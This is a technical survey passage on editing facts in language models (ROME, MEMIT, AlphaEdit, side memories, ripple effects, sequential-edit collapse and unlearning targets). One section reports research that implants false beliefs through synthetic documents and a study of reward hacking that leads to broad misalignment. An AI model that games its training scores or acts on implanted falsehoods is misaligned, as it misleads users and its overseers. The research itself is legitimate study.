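Their editing method, Rank-One Model Editing (ROME), builds on this result. To make the language model place the Space Needle in Paris instead of Seattle, ROME averages the key at the last token of "Space Needle" over a set of random openings placed before the name. An optimiser then searches for a value that would make "Paris" the likely answer if it replaced the layer's output at that token. A penalty discourages values that change how the model continues "Space Needle is a". These steps determine which value the layer should return for that key, but they don't yet change any weights.

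Because the key represents the subject, other facts about the subject also depend on that key. A question about "the prime minister of the United Kingdom" can refer to today or to 2025. If the language model computes much the same key for both, the new value has to produce Burnham for today and Starmer for 2025, and a penalty on one prompt does not ensure that. Edits also work in only one direction. Meng and colleagues note that "The iconic landmark in Seattle is the Space Needle" would need a separate edit.

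### The smallest disturbance

Suppose training has stored values for the keys k<sub>1</sub>, k<sub>2</sub> and so on. Let k<sub>e</sub> be the key to edit, and r the difference between the value it should return and the value it returns now. The edit adds a matrix Δ to the weights, and it succeeds if Δk<sub>e</sub> = r. Many matrices satisfy this, and ROME uses the one that least changes the values returned for the stored keys.

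The derivation assumes that training has already fitted the stored pairs as well as a single matrix can. Under that assumption, adding Δ raises the total squared error by the sum of |Δk<sub>i</sub>|² over the stored keys, which is the total squared change in the values they return. ROME minimises this sum subject to Δk<sub>e</sub> = r. Let C be the sum of k<sub>i</sub>k<sub>i</sub><sup>T</sup> over the stored keys, where T turns a column of numbers into a row. C records how strongly the stored keys use each direction in the space of keys. By the method of Lagrange multipliers, the minimum satisfies ΔC = Λk<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup> for some column of numbers Λ. If C has an inverse, then Δ = Λ(C<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>e</sub>)<sup>T</sup>, and the condition Δk<sub>e</sub> = r determines Λ:

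Δ = r (C<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>e</sub>)<sup>T</sup> / (k<sub>e</sub><sup>T</sup>C<sup>−1</sup>k<sub>e</sub>)

Nobody has a list of the keys that training stored, so Meng and colleagues estimate C from a sample of Wikipedia text.

A layer with two weights illustrates the formula. Both weights are 1, so the output is the sum of the two numbers in the key. The key (1, 0) returns 1, which a developer wants to preserve. The key (1, 1) returns 2, but the developer wants 5, so r is 3. The smallest change that achieves this adds 1.5 to each weight. The output for (1, 1) becomes 5, but the output for (1, 0) also rises, from 1 to 2.5.

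ROME makes this edit if (1, 0) and (0, 1) are each stored once, because C then weights all directions equally. If (1, 0) occurs nine times as often as (0, 1), the edit becomes (0.3, 2.7). The output for the common key rises only to 1.3, while the output for the rare key rises to 3.7. ROME thus changes the weights most in directions that are rare among the keys from the sampled text. If (1, 0) is the only stored key, C has no inverse and the formula can't be used, but the minimisation still gives the edit (0, 3), which leaves the output for (1, 0) at 1.

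### Many edits at once

ROME writes one fact at a time. Meng, Sharma and colleagues (2022), in *Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer*, extended it to thousands with a method called MEMIT. It minimises the squared errors on the old pairs plus the squared errors on the new ones. If N is the matrix whose columns are the new keys, and R the matrix whose columns are the changes their values need, the solution is:

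Δ = RN<sup>T</sup>(C + NN<sup>T</sup>)<sup>−1</sup>

Here C is the average of kk<sup>T</sup> over sampled keys, multiplied by a number, typically 15,000, that sets how much old pairs count relative to new ones.

According to *A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024), the main difference between the two objectives is that ROME requires the layer to return the new value exactly, while MEMIT allows an error. In the small example, with (1, 0) and (0, 1) each stored once and all errors counted equally, MEMIT adds (1, 1) to the weights. The edited output reaches 4 instead of 5, and the two stored outputs each rise from 1 to 2.

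MEMIT also spreads its changes across several layers. In GPT-J, a language model with 6 billion weights, it changes six. It first computes the hidden state after the last of the six that would give the new answer. It then changes the first layer to close a sixth of the gap to that state, the second to close a fifth of what remains, and so on, recomputing all keys after each step. After MEMIT edited 10,000 real facts from zsRE, a question-answering data set, GPT-J gave the requested answer to 96.7% of the edited prompts, compared with only 21.0% after 10,000 ROME edits in a row.

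### When one layer can take an edit without loss

*AlphaEdit* (Fang, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) allows only changes with Δk = 0 for every preserved key, so it does not trade old values against new ones. This means that the rows of Δ lie in what the paper calls the null space of those keys. A lossless edit, which stores the new value without changing any preserved one, exists if and only if the edited key lies outside the span of the preserved keys, meaning that it cannot be written as a sum of multiples of them.

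Suppose first that k<sub>e</sub> is in the span, so that k<sub>e</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>k<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>k<sub>n</sub>. Then Δk<sub>e</sub> = a<sub>1</sub>Δk<sub>1</sub> + … + a<sub>n</sub>Δk<sub>n</sub>. Every term on the right is zero, so the value for k<sub>e</sub> cannot change. Now suppose that k<sub>e</sub> is outside the span. Subtract from it the nearest point in the span. The remainder u is not zero, and it is perpendicular to every preserved key. The required edit is:

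Δ = ru<sup>T</sup> / (u<sup>T</sup>u)

The value for each preserved key k stays the same because u<sup>T</sup>k = 0, and the value for k<sub>e</sub> changes by exactly r because u<sup>T</sup>k<sub>e</sub> = u<sup>T</sup>u.

In the example, the part of (1, 1) perpendicular to (1, 0) is (0, 1). The edit is therefore (0, 3), and the new weights (1, 4) return 1 for the preserved key and 5 for the edited one. If the developer must also preserve (0, 1), no edit works, because (1, 1) is the sum of the two preserved keys and its output must be the sum of their outputs, 2.

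| Edit | New weights | Output for (1, 0), originally 1 | Output for (0, 1), originally 1 | Output for (1, 1), originally 2, should be 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ROME, both other keys stored once | (2.5, 2.5) | 2.5 | 2.5 | 5 |
| MEMIT, both other keys stored once | (2, 2) | 2 | 2 | 4 |
| Projection, only (1, 0) preserved | (1, 4) | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Projection, both other keys preserved | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

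Because the layer is linear, fixing some of its outputs determines another. Similarly, Horn rules that allow a table containing only A and a table containing only B must also allow the empty table.

The span condition also limits how many edits a layer can take. If keys have d numbers, then d independent preserved keys span the whole space and leave no room for an edit. Several edits made at once must also be compatible with one another. With (1, 0) preserved, any lossless edit that changes the output for (1, 1) from 2 to 5 also changes the output for (1, 2) from 3 to 9, so a developer can't choose those two outputs independently.

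When a lossless edit exists, the objectives of ROME and MEMIT select one. In both formulas, C is a term that protects old knowledge, although Suresh and Hariharan (2026), in *Reproducibility Study of "AlphaEdit"*, describe the methods as having no such term. AlphaEdit differs when the protected keys leave no room for a lossless edit. ROME and MEMIT then make an edit that causes some disturbance, while an exact projection makes no edit.

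In practice, AlphaEdit's guarantee that an edit preserves existing values is close to exact, but it covers only a sample. Fang and colleagues compute the preserved keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts. A key has far fewer than 100,000 numbers, so this many keys can easily use every direction at least slightly. The researchers therefore treat a direction as free for edits if its eigenvalue, which measures how strongly the sampled keys use it, is at most 0.01. With this threshold, the total squared disturbance of the sampled values can reach one hundredth of the squared size of the weight change.

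They also penalize the size of the change and any disturbance to earlier edits. In the small example, the size penalty would shrink the edit from (0, 3) to (0, 1.5), so the edited output would reach only 3.5. Suresh and Hariharan found that AlphaEdit kept working through 3,000 sequential edits but deteriorated around 5,000, and they suggest that the free directions may run out.

### From one layer to the whole language model

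If every token of a prompt has a preserved key, the edited layer returns the same values as before, so later layers receive the same input and the answer stays the same. If any token has a different key, the answer may change. Preserving the layer's values is stricter than necessary to preserve the answer, because later layers may ignore part of a value. The span condition applies to only one layer, so a change that is impossible there may be possible elsewhere in the network.

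The picture of a memory also depends on the value entering the hidden state unchanged, but Google's Gemma 2 models rescale it first. Suresh and Hariharan suspect this rescaling is why AlphaEdit made the new answer more likely than the old one in only 45.25% of its edits to a small Gemma 2 model, compared with 99.80% for a Qwen2.5 model.

Hewitt, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Model Editing with Canonical Examples*, set a limit on the behaviour of the whole language model. A developer supplies one simple example for each change. "The capital of Mauritius is Port Louis" should become more probable, and "All researchers are coldhearted" less probable. An example can also ask for balance, so that "he" and "she" are about equally likely after "The nurse said". These examples cover the add and remove lists of a change request. For the keep list, the researchers measure the average loss on general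 text, where the loss on a token is minus the logarithm of the probability that the language model gave it. The edited model is acceptable if

average loss after the edit ≤ (1 + ε) × average loss before it

The values used for ε are 0.001, 0.0001 and 0.00001. To pass the test on Mauritius, the language model must give Port Louis a probability of at least 20% at the right point in a longer, more natural paragraph. Other paragraphs mention Mauritius but have a different city as the right answer, to test whether the edit has spread too far.

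Damage to particular answers can go undetected even under a strict bound on average loss. If the average loss is 3, an ε of 0.0001 permits a rise of 0.0003. The loss on one token in 10,000 could then rise by 3, which cuts that token's probability to about a twentieth, while the loss on the others stays the same. If the loss on other tokens fell, the bound would permit more damage. The separate paragraphs about other cities are meant to detect some of this damage.

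Hewitt and colleagues compared three methods on the Pythia family of language models, with ε set to 0.0001. LoRA, which trains a small correction to chosen weight matrices, did best on average. MEMIT did worse, partly because it must be told which words name the subject. On country capitals, it raised the largest model's success rate by only 2.7 percentage points when given plain sentences, but by 21.0 points when the researchers marked the subject.

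A language model designed for editing, called a Backpack, gave better results. It gives each word in its vocabulary several vectors and predicts the next token from a weighted sum of the vectors for the words so far. Changing the vectors for part of the name "Nauru" affects only text that contains that fragment. Under the strictest bound, fine-tuning about ten vectors per example raised the success rate by 4.8 points on average, compared with 0.3 for fine-tuning all the weights. The researchers then added the difference between the edited and unedited Backpack's predictions to those of the much larger GPT-J. This raised GPT-J's success rate by 4.1 points without changing its weights, compared with 1.0 for applying LoRA to GPT-J itself.

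### Newer ways to protect old behaviour

*CrispEdit* (Ikram, Firouzkouhi and colleagues, 2026) also minimises the loss on the new answers while limiting the added loss on a reference text. Near the old weights, the reference loss rises steeply in some directions and hardly at all in others. CrispEdit measures this curvature on a sample of Wikipedia text. It then fine-tunes the language model on the new answers, but removes the part of each step that points in a steep direction. Storing the full curvature would take too much memory, so CrispEdit approximates it with two smaller matrices for each layer.

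The CrispEdit paper proves that, within a single layer, every change that leaves the sampled values intact also lies in a flat direction of its curvature measure. The converse is false. If later layers don't use one number in a value, changing that number doesn't affect the output, yet AlphaEdit's projection still blocks the change. CrispEdit can therefore change the weights in more directions than AlphaEdit, and it can edit several layers at once. Its protection is local, since a direction that is flat near the old weights may become steep further away.

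Ikram and colleagues made 3,000 edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a language model with 8 billion weights. They prompted the edited model with and without question-answering context, let it answer in its own words, and used another language model to judge whether it gave the new answer. The table gives the percentage of successful edits on zsRE and on WikiBigEdit, another set of factual questions.

| Method | zsRE, with context | zsRE, without | WikiBigEdit, with context | WikiBigEdit, without |
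|---|---|---|---|---|
| CrispEdit | 80.5 | 57.4 | 77.0 | 28.4 |
| AlphaEdit | 70.1 | 48.1 | 72.9 | 73.9 |
| UltraEdit | 20.0 | 22.7 | 59.2 | 55.4 |
| MEMIT | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0.0 | 0.0 |

CrispEdit leads in three columns, but AlphaEdit is far ahead in the fourth, so the strongest editor depends on how people will ask the questions. CrispEdit made the zsRE edits in about four minutes, while AlphaEdit took more than seven hours.

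UltraEdit (Gu, Huang and colleagues, 2025), the third method in the table, uses no sample of old text. For each edit, it records a layer's hidden state and the gradient, which gives the direction to move the layer's output to make the new answer more likely. It rescales both using running averages over all edits so far. A single formula then gives the weight change that best produces the desired movements while staying small.

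Gu and colleagues argue that the rescaling makes old knowledge use all directions about equally, so that a small weight change disturbs that knowledge only slightly. But rescaling each number separately does not remove the correlations between numbers, and the final formula uses the hidden states from before the rescaling. In the two-weight example, a method that only balances the wanted change against the size of the edit would change the weights by (1, 1), regardless of which keys the developer wants to preserve.

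After 2 million edits with UltraEdit, Llama-3-8B-Instruct still gave 83.45% of the new answers in Gu and colleagues' own test. Ikram and colleagues object that such tests overestimate success, because they give the model the correct earlier tokens as it produces each token of the answer. Gu and colleagues report that UltraEdit also outperforms competing methods when another language model judges the answers.

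*LOKI* (Eskandar, Sirera Perelló and colleagues, 2026) chooses different layers for each edit and projects the training steps onto the null space of the weights. It reports up to 14% higher average accuracy than earlier methods, again without any data on old knowledge. But a direction that the weights map to zero can still overlap with a preserved key. In the example, the weights (1, 1) map the direction (1, −1) to zero, since 1 − 1 = 0, yet the preserved key (1, 0) lies partly along it. This projection therefore lacks AlphaEdit's guarantee for sampled keys.

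None of these methods minimises the change in behaviour over all inputs:

| Method | What it minimises | What limits the change elsewhere |
|---|---|---|
| ROME | The change in one layer's values for sampled keys | The same quantity, since the new value is a fixed requirement |
| MEMIT | Errors on new values plus errors on sampled old ones | The weight given to old errors |
| AlphaEdit | Errors on new values, the size of the edit and the disturbance of earlier edits | A ban on directions that sampled keys use noticeably |
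| Canonical examples | The loss on one example per change | A bound on average loss over general text |
| CrispEdit | The loss on the new answers | A ban on directions in which the loss on sampled text curves steeply |
| UltraEdit | Errors on the wanted movements plus the size of the edit | The penalty on size |

### Memories beside the weights

Another family of editors leaves the original weights alone and stores the edits separately. *Memory-Based Model Editing at Scale* (2022) introduced SERAC, which keeps a written list of edits and adds two small networks. The first predicts whether a new question falls within the scope of a stored edit. If it does, the second answers the question using the edit as input. Otherwise, the original language model answers as before. The first network trains on questions inside and outside the scope of edits, and the second only on questions inside it, paired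 with the right answers. *Learning from models beyond fine-tuning* (2023), a survey, criticises SERAC for relying too heavily on such training data.

GRACE determines inside a layer whether to use a stored value. According to *Evaluating and Understanding Model Editing for Medical Vision Language Models* (2026), each entry in its memory has a key, a value and a radius. When a prompt arrives, GRACE finds the stored key nearest to the current hidden state. If the distance is within that key's radius, GRACE uses the key's value. Otherwise, the original computation continues.

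A side memory solves the two-weight problem, which no change of weights could solve. The memory stores the key (1, 1) with the value 5 and a radius of 0.5. Both (1, 0) and (0, 1) are at a distance of 1 from the key, outside the radius, so they still return 1. The edit works because the layer and its memory together are no longer linear. Of the editors here, those with a side memory come closest to rectification, which changes only the cases that a rule names.

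Someone still has to choose a radius that covers the right cases. A radius of more than 1 would also cover both preserved keys. *Aging with GRACE* (2022) reports that entries with small radii cover very few rephrased questions, and that larger radii cover more. With an initial radius of 0.1, the memory eventually covered 60% of the rephrased questions, but it needed 547 entries. In the prime minister example, a small radius may miss a question about the prime minister's wife, and a large one may make the model answer "Burnham" for 2025. The original weights still contain the old answer, so the model may give it whenever a prompt falls outside the radius.

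*WISE* (2024) stores all its edits in a copy of one layer's value matrix. For each input, it computes a score from the layer's activity and uses the edited copy if the score exceeds a threshold. Training pushes the scores of edited questions well above those of unrelated ones. Inputs that score below the threshold go through the original matrix, so their answers do not change. *REPAIR* (2025) adds error feedback and distillation to this design. In distillation, one network learns from the outputs of another.

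*MEMOIR* (2025) addresses interference between edits. It gives a layer a second matrix, initially all zeros, and adds that matrix's output to the original matrix's output. Each edit writes to its own selection of columns in the new matrix, and a prompt activates only the columns relevant to it. New edits therefore overwrite fewer old ones than they would if every edit wrote to the whole matrix.

Neither large comparison settles how side-memory editors rank against the best methods that change weights. Ikram and colleagues did not include any. Gu and colleagues included *WISE*, but their main results do not cover *MEMOIR* or *REPAIR*. After 20,000 zsRE edits, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave 40.94% of the new answers with *WISE*, compared with 90.07% with UltraEdit.

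## What an edit changes besides its target

Suppose Claire moves from Lyon to Lisbon, and a developer edits a language model to give Lisbon as her home. If someone then asks which language her neighbours speak, the answer should change from French to Portuguese. Her mother tongue should still be French. An edit that succeeds on its own prompt can therefore still fail, either by leaving the answer about the neighbours unchanged or by changing the answer about her mother tongue. Researchers call both the wanted and the unwanted changes "ripple effects".

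### Consequences that do not follow

*ChainEdit* (2025) credits *Evaluating the Ripple Effects of Knowledge Editing in Language Models* (2023) with the first systematic test of both. Its test set, RippleEdits, has six criteria:

| Criterion | Example |
|---|---|
| Logical generalization | Lisbon's residents now include Claire. |
| Compositionality I | Claire's neighbours speak Portuguese. |
| Compositionality II | If Claire is Paul's sister, Paul's sister lives in Lisbon. |
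| Subject aliasing | The new answer also appears when a question uses Claire's nickname. |
| Preservation | An edit that gives Claire another brother does not remove the brothers she had. |
| Relation specificity | Claire's mother tongue is still French. |

*Knowledge Editing for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) points out that scores on this test count only the edits that succeeded on their own prompt. In its experiments, between 18 and 99 of the 100 edits met that condition, depending on the method and the language model. An editor that succeeds only on easy facts can therefore get a misleadingly high score for handling consequences.

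Questions that combine several facts are hard for edited language models. *Norm Anchors Make Model Edits Last* (Liu, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) reports that after 100 edits, the share of correct answers to such questions from the MQuAKE collection was 16.2% with AlphaEdit, 14.5% with MEMIT and 3.3% with ROME. Direct questions are much easier. In a different experiment with MQuAKE facts, a model edited with AlphaEdit gave the new answer to 91.4% of the edited prompts.

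One remedy is to edit the consequences too. *K-Edit* (2025) first changes the requested fact and then edits related facts. It scored 14.5 and 17.0 on multi-step questions in two settings, but 12.6 and 12.7 when it computed all the edits at once. Even the better scores are low, and someone has to supply the related facts.

### A comparison with an exact reasoner

Many consequences of an edit are only probable, so it is hard to say what an edited language model should answer. Hase and colleagues avoided this problem by building a small artificial world in which they could calculate the correct probabilities.

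Hase and colleagues generated a corpus of 204 million tokens from Wikidata, a public database of facts. Its basic sentences have a subject, a relation and an object, as in "Arthur Green educated at GT school of architecture". The corpus covers 100,000 true facts and also contains false versions, but the true version is always the most frequent. Some facts make others more likely. For example, a person's school affects their occupation, and their birthplace affects their citizenship. They trained a transformer with 83 million weights on this corpus until it had memorised more than 90% of the facts.

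They compared it with a Bayesian reasoner that works by counting. For each subject and relation, the reasoner starts with one imaginary observation of every possible object and adds one for each sentence in the corpus. It predicts an occupation from the person's likely schools:

p(occupation) = the sum over schools of p(occupation given the school) × p(school)

Suppose there are only two schools, and the corpus puts Arthur at the first eight times and at the second twice. The reasoner gives the second school a probability of (2 + 1) / (10 + 2) = 0.25. If 10% of the first school's graduates and 90% of the second's are politicians, Arthur is a politician with probability 0.75 × 0.1 + 0.25 × 0.9 = 0.30. A developer then requests an edit that puts him at the second school. In one version of the test, the reasoner counts this as 1,000 new observations, which raises the probability of the second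 school to 0.99 and the probability that he is a politician to 0.89. This is conditioning on strong evidence, so the experiment tests revision rather than update.

The researchers prepared 5,000 test cases and edited the transformer with a very small LoRA correction. The table covers the edits that changed the reasoner's answer about a consequence. The error is the average gap between the transformer's probabilities and the reasoner's.

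| Question about | Accuracy before | Accuracy after | Error before | Error after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The edited fact | 0.90 | 1.00 | 0.20 | 0.04 |
| Its consequence for the same subject | 0.97 | 0.01 | 0.34 | 0.59 |
| The same relation for another subject | 0.91 | 0.90 | 0.21 | 0.20 |
| The dependent relation for another subject | 0.98 | 0.98 | 0.34 | 0.34 |

The transformer probably did not forget people's occupations, despite its accuracy of 0.01. Hase and colleagues mark each answer against the reasoner's answer at that point, so a transformer that kept its old answers would score close to zero. In one of their examples, an edit changes Grace Stone Coates's university to San Salvador University, which should change her most likely occupation from Hollywood producer to politician. The transformer learned the new university but did not update her occupation.

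The result is exact, but it concerns one editing method and a tiny network that was bad at logic even before any edit. The probabilities it gave to a statement and its negation should have summed to 1, but the sum was off by 0.22 on average. Hase and colleagues accept that a larger language model might do better.

### Edits that ignore the word "not"

Larger language models have a related problem. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) tested nine editors, including MEMIT and AlphaEdit. One edit changes the mother tongue of the actress Danielle Darrieux from French to English. After this edit, the model should not complete "The mother language of Danielle Darrieux is not" with "English".

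Across 2,000 AlphaEdit edits from CounterFact, a collection of invented changes to true facts, Llama-3-8B-Instruct gave the new answer to 95.6% of the ordinary prompts and 73.1% of the negated ones. When the edits themselves contained a negation, such as "is not English", the model still gave the answer that the edit had negated (here, "English") to 83.0% of the ordinary prompts.

Liu, Xu and colleagues conclude that editors link the subject's name to the new word and mostly ignore the words in between. This is plausible because these editors store a new value for the key at the last token of the name, and a token's hidden state depends only on the text up to that point. The key at "Darrieux" is therefore the same whether the next words are "is" or "is not", and only later processing can distinguish the two sentences.

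The effect varies, though. In one of the four data sets, Llama gave the new answer to only 4.2 to 8.2% of the negated prompts, depending on which of the nine editors was used. Some of the failures may also come from a general weakness with negation. Testing this would require checking how often an unedited language model continues "is not" with "French".

In a second test, the model must judge whether the edited sentence is true or false. After AlphaEdit, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct completed 86.0% of the CounterFact sentences correctly but gave the right true-or-false answer for only 31.2% of them, which is worse than guessing. After MEMIT, the figures were 93.4% and 37.3%.

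### Facts implanted with documents

Training on invented documents handles the consequences of a false fact much better than editing the weights directly. Slocum and colleagues compared the two in Llama 3.3 70B Instruct. AlphaEdit accepts only short statements, so for each false fact they split the description of a world where it is true into one-sentence edits. This puts AlphaEdit at a disadvantage, because a statement such as "the amendment passed by 52%-48%" is too short to identify the vote, and adding the missing context makes the edit less precise. Supplying many rewordings of each statement did not consistently improve the results.

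For the other method, a language model wrote 40,000 documents per fact, at a cost of about $80, and the researchers mixed them with as many ordinary web pages. The false belief usually appeared between 2,000 and 10,000 documents. Variety mattered more than number for indirect consequences. A model trained on 40,000 paraphrases of one description did about as well on direct questions but much worse on tasks that involved the fact only indirectly. The documents presumably help by stating many of the consequences, much as a developer would in a very long add list. They don't state all of them, since a model trained on a false law of gravity also changed its estimates of how likely astronomers are to find planets around other stars.

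Slocum and colleagues also used probes, simple classifiers that read a network's internal activity. Probes trained on ordinary true and false statements mostly classified the implanted falsehoods as true. Probes trained to detect implanted falsehoods still found most of them, missing only plausible ones about recent events, including every one set after the end of the language model's training data.

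In a later study, *Shallow Beliefs*, Jose and Stastny (2026) conclude that training on documents can predictably steer a language model by adding new associations, but has difficulty overriding old ones. They studied reward hacking, in which an AI system gets a high score in training by exploiting a flaw in the scoring. Language models that learn to do this can start to misbehave in other ways. To try to break this link, Jose and Stastny trained language models on documents that describe reward hacking as acceptable, then taught them to reward hack. The models spoke well of reward hacking but still became broadly misaligned. Presenting reward hacking as acceptable during the later training did prevent the misalignment.

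Training on documents can also change answers that should stay the same. A language model trained on documents containing a false fact about Relyvrio, a drug for the nerve disease ALS, brought up the drug when someone asked how to choose a career in healthcare policy. Mixing in web pages and starting each document with a tag that the model did not learn to produce both reduced this. Even then, the trained model mentioned implanted topics somewhat more often than the original model did.

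### Unwanted changes after one edit

CounterFact uses neighbouring facts to test for unwanted changes. After the edit to Darrieux's mother tongue, for example, the model should still give French as Montesquieu's native language. *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023) made this test harder by putting the edited sentence before the test prompt.

A single edit with a current method does little harm on the standard test. Liu, Zhu and colleagues made 1,000 separate edits to Llama-3-8B, each starting from the original weights. The model still preferred the correct answer for 88.7% of the neighbouring facts after MEMIT edits and 86.7% after AlphaEdit, compared with 89.8% for the unedited model on the full collection.

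An earlier paper, *The Butterfly Effect of Model Editing* (2024), reported much worse damage, with one ROME edit able to ruin a whole language model. That result came from code that computed ROME's keys inconsistently, and researchers now use a corrected version. In *RippleBench*, Rinberg, Shilov and colleagues (2025) report that unlearning also affects neighbouring topics, with smaller losses for topics further from the target.

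### Thousands of edits

Damage accumulates over successive edits. According to *O-Edit* (2024), MEMIT still worked after 200 edits but deteriorated rapidly after 500. After 1,500 edits to Mistral-7B, its success rate was about 20%, and only about 5% of unrelated answers were intact.

Liu, Zhu and colleagues applied all 20,877 CounterFact edits to Llama-3-8B one at a time. The table gives percentages, and the last row is their own method.

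| Editor | New answer preferred | New answer preferred after rewording | Neighbouring facts preserved |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 7 | 9 | 90 |
| MEMIT | 51 | 51 | 49 |
| UltraEdit | 60 | 53 | 44 |
| AlphaEdit | 66 | 59 | 50 |
| Norm-Anchor Scaling | 98 | 83 | 60 |

The test only checks which of two answers is more probable, so a network that produced nonsense would score about 50 in every column, and MEMIT's results look like that. UltraEdit did better on the zsRE questions, giving 78% of the new answers after 19,086 edits, though Gu and colleagues reported 90% after 20,000 edits in their own test.

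General abilities also collapsed with MEMIT, AlphaEdit and two related editors. The researchers tracked tasks in the style of GLUE, a set of language tests that includes judging a review's sentiment and deciding whether one sentence follows from another. Scores fell to nearly zero, typically within 4,000 edits. With Norm-Anchor Scaling, most scores stayed stable to the end, although paraphrase recognition declined noticeably.

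Liu, Zhu and colleagues blame growing weights. Write |W|² for the sum of the squared weights in the edited matrix, k for the key, and v<sub>old</sub> and v<sub>new</sub> for the values before and after the edit. If the editor treats all directions equally, then

|W<sub>after</sub>|² = |W<sub>before</sub>|² + (|v<sub>new</sub>|² − |v<sub>old</sub>|²) / |k|²

In the layer with two weights, ROME changed the weights from (1, 1) to (2.5, 2.5) to raise the output for the key (1, 1) from 2 to 5. The sum of the squared weights rose from 2 to 12.5, which matches the formula: 2 + (25 − 4) / 2 = 12.5.

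An edit enlarges the weights when the new value is larger than the old one. Larger weights also lead the optimiser to choose larger new values for later edits. The researchers found that both |v<sub>old</sub>|² and |v<sub>new</sub>|² rise roughly in line with |W|², but |v<sub>new</sub>|² rises faster. Each edit therefore multiplies |W|² by roughly the same factor, slightly above 1. If the factor were 1.001, |W|² would be 2.7 times its original size after 1,000 edits and more than 50 times after 4,000. AlphaEdit penalises the size of each change, but this does not stop the values from growing.

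Norm-Anchor Scaling keeps each new value's direction but resets its length to the average from trial edits on the original language model. This delayed AlphaEdit's collapse from about 4,000 edits to beyond 21,000, which is good evidence that growing weights cause much of the damage. They can't be the only cause, because MEMIT still collapsed at about 1,500 edits with the correction and at 400 without it. The share of neighbouring facts that the method preserved fell from 90% to 60%.

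Edits can also interfere with each other. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) found that a first edit survived much less well if the last edit concerned the same subject, perhaps because facts about one subject have similar keys. It tested ROME, MEMIT and a related method on older language models such as GPT-J. Editing the same fact repeatedly, as a developer would need to do to keep the name of the prime minister up to date, also causes problems. *FAME* (2024) found that two edits to one fact substantially reduced accuracy for every method except its own, which stores facts in a separate database.

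### When the language model writes its own answer

Most of the success rates so far come from tests that are easier than real use. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected questions that language models got wrong and used six editing methods to correct the answers one at a time. The edited Llama-2-7b-chat was right 38.5% of the time on average when it had to answer in the normal way, compared with about 96% on standard editing tests. The same gap appeared on older data sets, so the new questions were not the main cause of the gap.

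Standard tests supply the correct earlier tokens while the language model produces its answer, and cut the answer off at the correct length. In normal use, an early mistake affects everything after it, and an edited language model may not stop when its answer is complete. One model, when asked who got the first Nobel Prize in physics, kept repeating "Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen". Yang and colleagues measured the effect of the cut-off on Llama-3-8B, using another language model to judge the answers. In the table, FT-M is a form of fine-tuning, and the figures are percentages of correct answers.

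| Editor | Answer cut to the correct length | Language model decides when to stop | Same, with instructions in the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| FT-M | 100 | 20 | 53 |
| ROME (corrected version) | 95 | 48 | 56 |
| MEMIT | 89 | 46 | 53 |
| GRACE | 99 | 30 | 0 |
| WISE | 70 | 5 | 11 |

After 1,000 edits in a row, FT-M averaged 40.5% across three language models, compared with 9.3% for the other editors. GRACE, which stores edits in a side memory, left every unrelated answer in the test unchanged but gave only about 2% of the new answers. Yang and colleagues also found that MEMIT works best when it makes all its edits in a single batch. When they split 100 edits into five batches, the later batches erased much of what the first had written.

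Newer methods do better on realistic tests. In the comparison by Ikram and colleagues, which also let the language model write freely, models edited with CrispEdit or AlphaEdit still gave most of the new zsRE answers after 3,000 edits, at least when the prompt included question-answering context. The poor results for ROME and MEMIT, both from 2022, therefore don't represent the current state of editing. But the 98% for Norm-Anchor Scaling comes from comparing the probabilities of two answers, so it does not show that a language model would write the new answer correctly.

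### Adding a known fact, and changing the order

Postulate U2 requires that adding a fact the language model already encodes should change nothing. The usual test collections are poorly suited to checking this. Meng and colleagues filled CounterFact with statements to which language models assign low probability, because earlier tests had made editing look too easy. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) found that many edits in zsRE are already true, and that the text Llama-2-7b-chat wrote in those cases agreed much better with the edit. But U2 also requires the answers to all other questions to stay the same.

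ROME would probably violate U2. It leaves the weights unchanged only if the optimiser produces the value that the layer already returns. Because the optimiser is designed to make the requested answer more probable, it will usually produce a different value, even if that answer was already the most likely one. *OneEdit* (2024) avoids this with a separate record of facts. If the record already contains the requested fact, OneEdit makes no edit. If it contains a different answer, OneEdit first removes the earlier edit from the weights so that it doesn't interfere with the new one.

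The order of unrelated edits shouldn't matter either, at least under the update operators of Winslett and Forbus. But in practice, when *LEMoE* (2024) shuffled one set of edits, the performance of an editor that adds extra modules to the network varied by more than 20 points. Liu, Zhu and colleagues sorted 4,000 CounterFact edits by the size of the value each needed in the original language model. After 1,500 edits, AlphaEdit had an overall score of 82.8 with the smallest values first and 54.7 with the largest first. Norm-Anchor Scaling reduced AlphaEdit's difference between the best and worst of three orders from 28.1 points to 2.8. It helped MEMIT less in the long run. After 1,000 edits, MEMIT still scored 80.3 in the default order and 68.6 with the largest values first.

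## What a language model should say after unlearning

Someone who wants an answer removed from a language model rarely says what should replace it. But the probabilities of all possible answers to a prompt add up to 1, so any probability that an unlearning method takes from one answer has to go to others, which include "I don't know" and false statements.

Suppose a publisher withdraws a biography of a novelist, and a developer has to make a language model unlearn it. The biography gives Bergen as her birthplace. A magazine interview that stays in the training data mentions only that she was born on Norway's west coast. Bergen is the largest city there, so a language model trained without the biography might still name it fairly often. The table uses invented probabilities and allows only four answers for her birthplace.

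| | Bergen | Stavanger | Ålesund | "I don't know" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original language model | 0.90 | 0.04 | 0.03 | 0.03 |
| Target: retain-only model | 0.30 | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Target: refusal | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| Target: uniform spread | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Target: cap on Bergen | At most 0.05 | Not specified | Not specified | Not specified |
| Target: erasure | Possible | Possible | Possible | Does not apply |

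Katsuno and Mendelzon's erasure would add the nearest worlds where she was not born in Bergen as possibilities. If "born on the west coast" is a fixed rule, all three towns are possible, but erasure does not determine how likely each one is.

Erasure also does not depend on where a belief came from. If the interview had named Bergen too, the retain-only model would still answer "Bergen" with confidence, but erasure would remove the belief anyway. Two language models that give identical answers can also have different retain-only models, if one learned the birthplace from the biography alone and the other from both sources.

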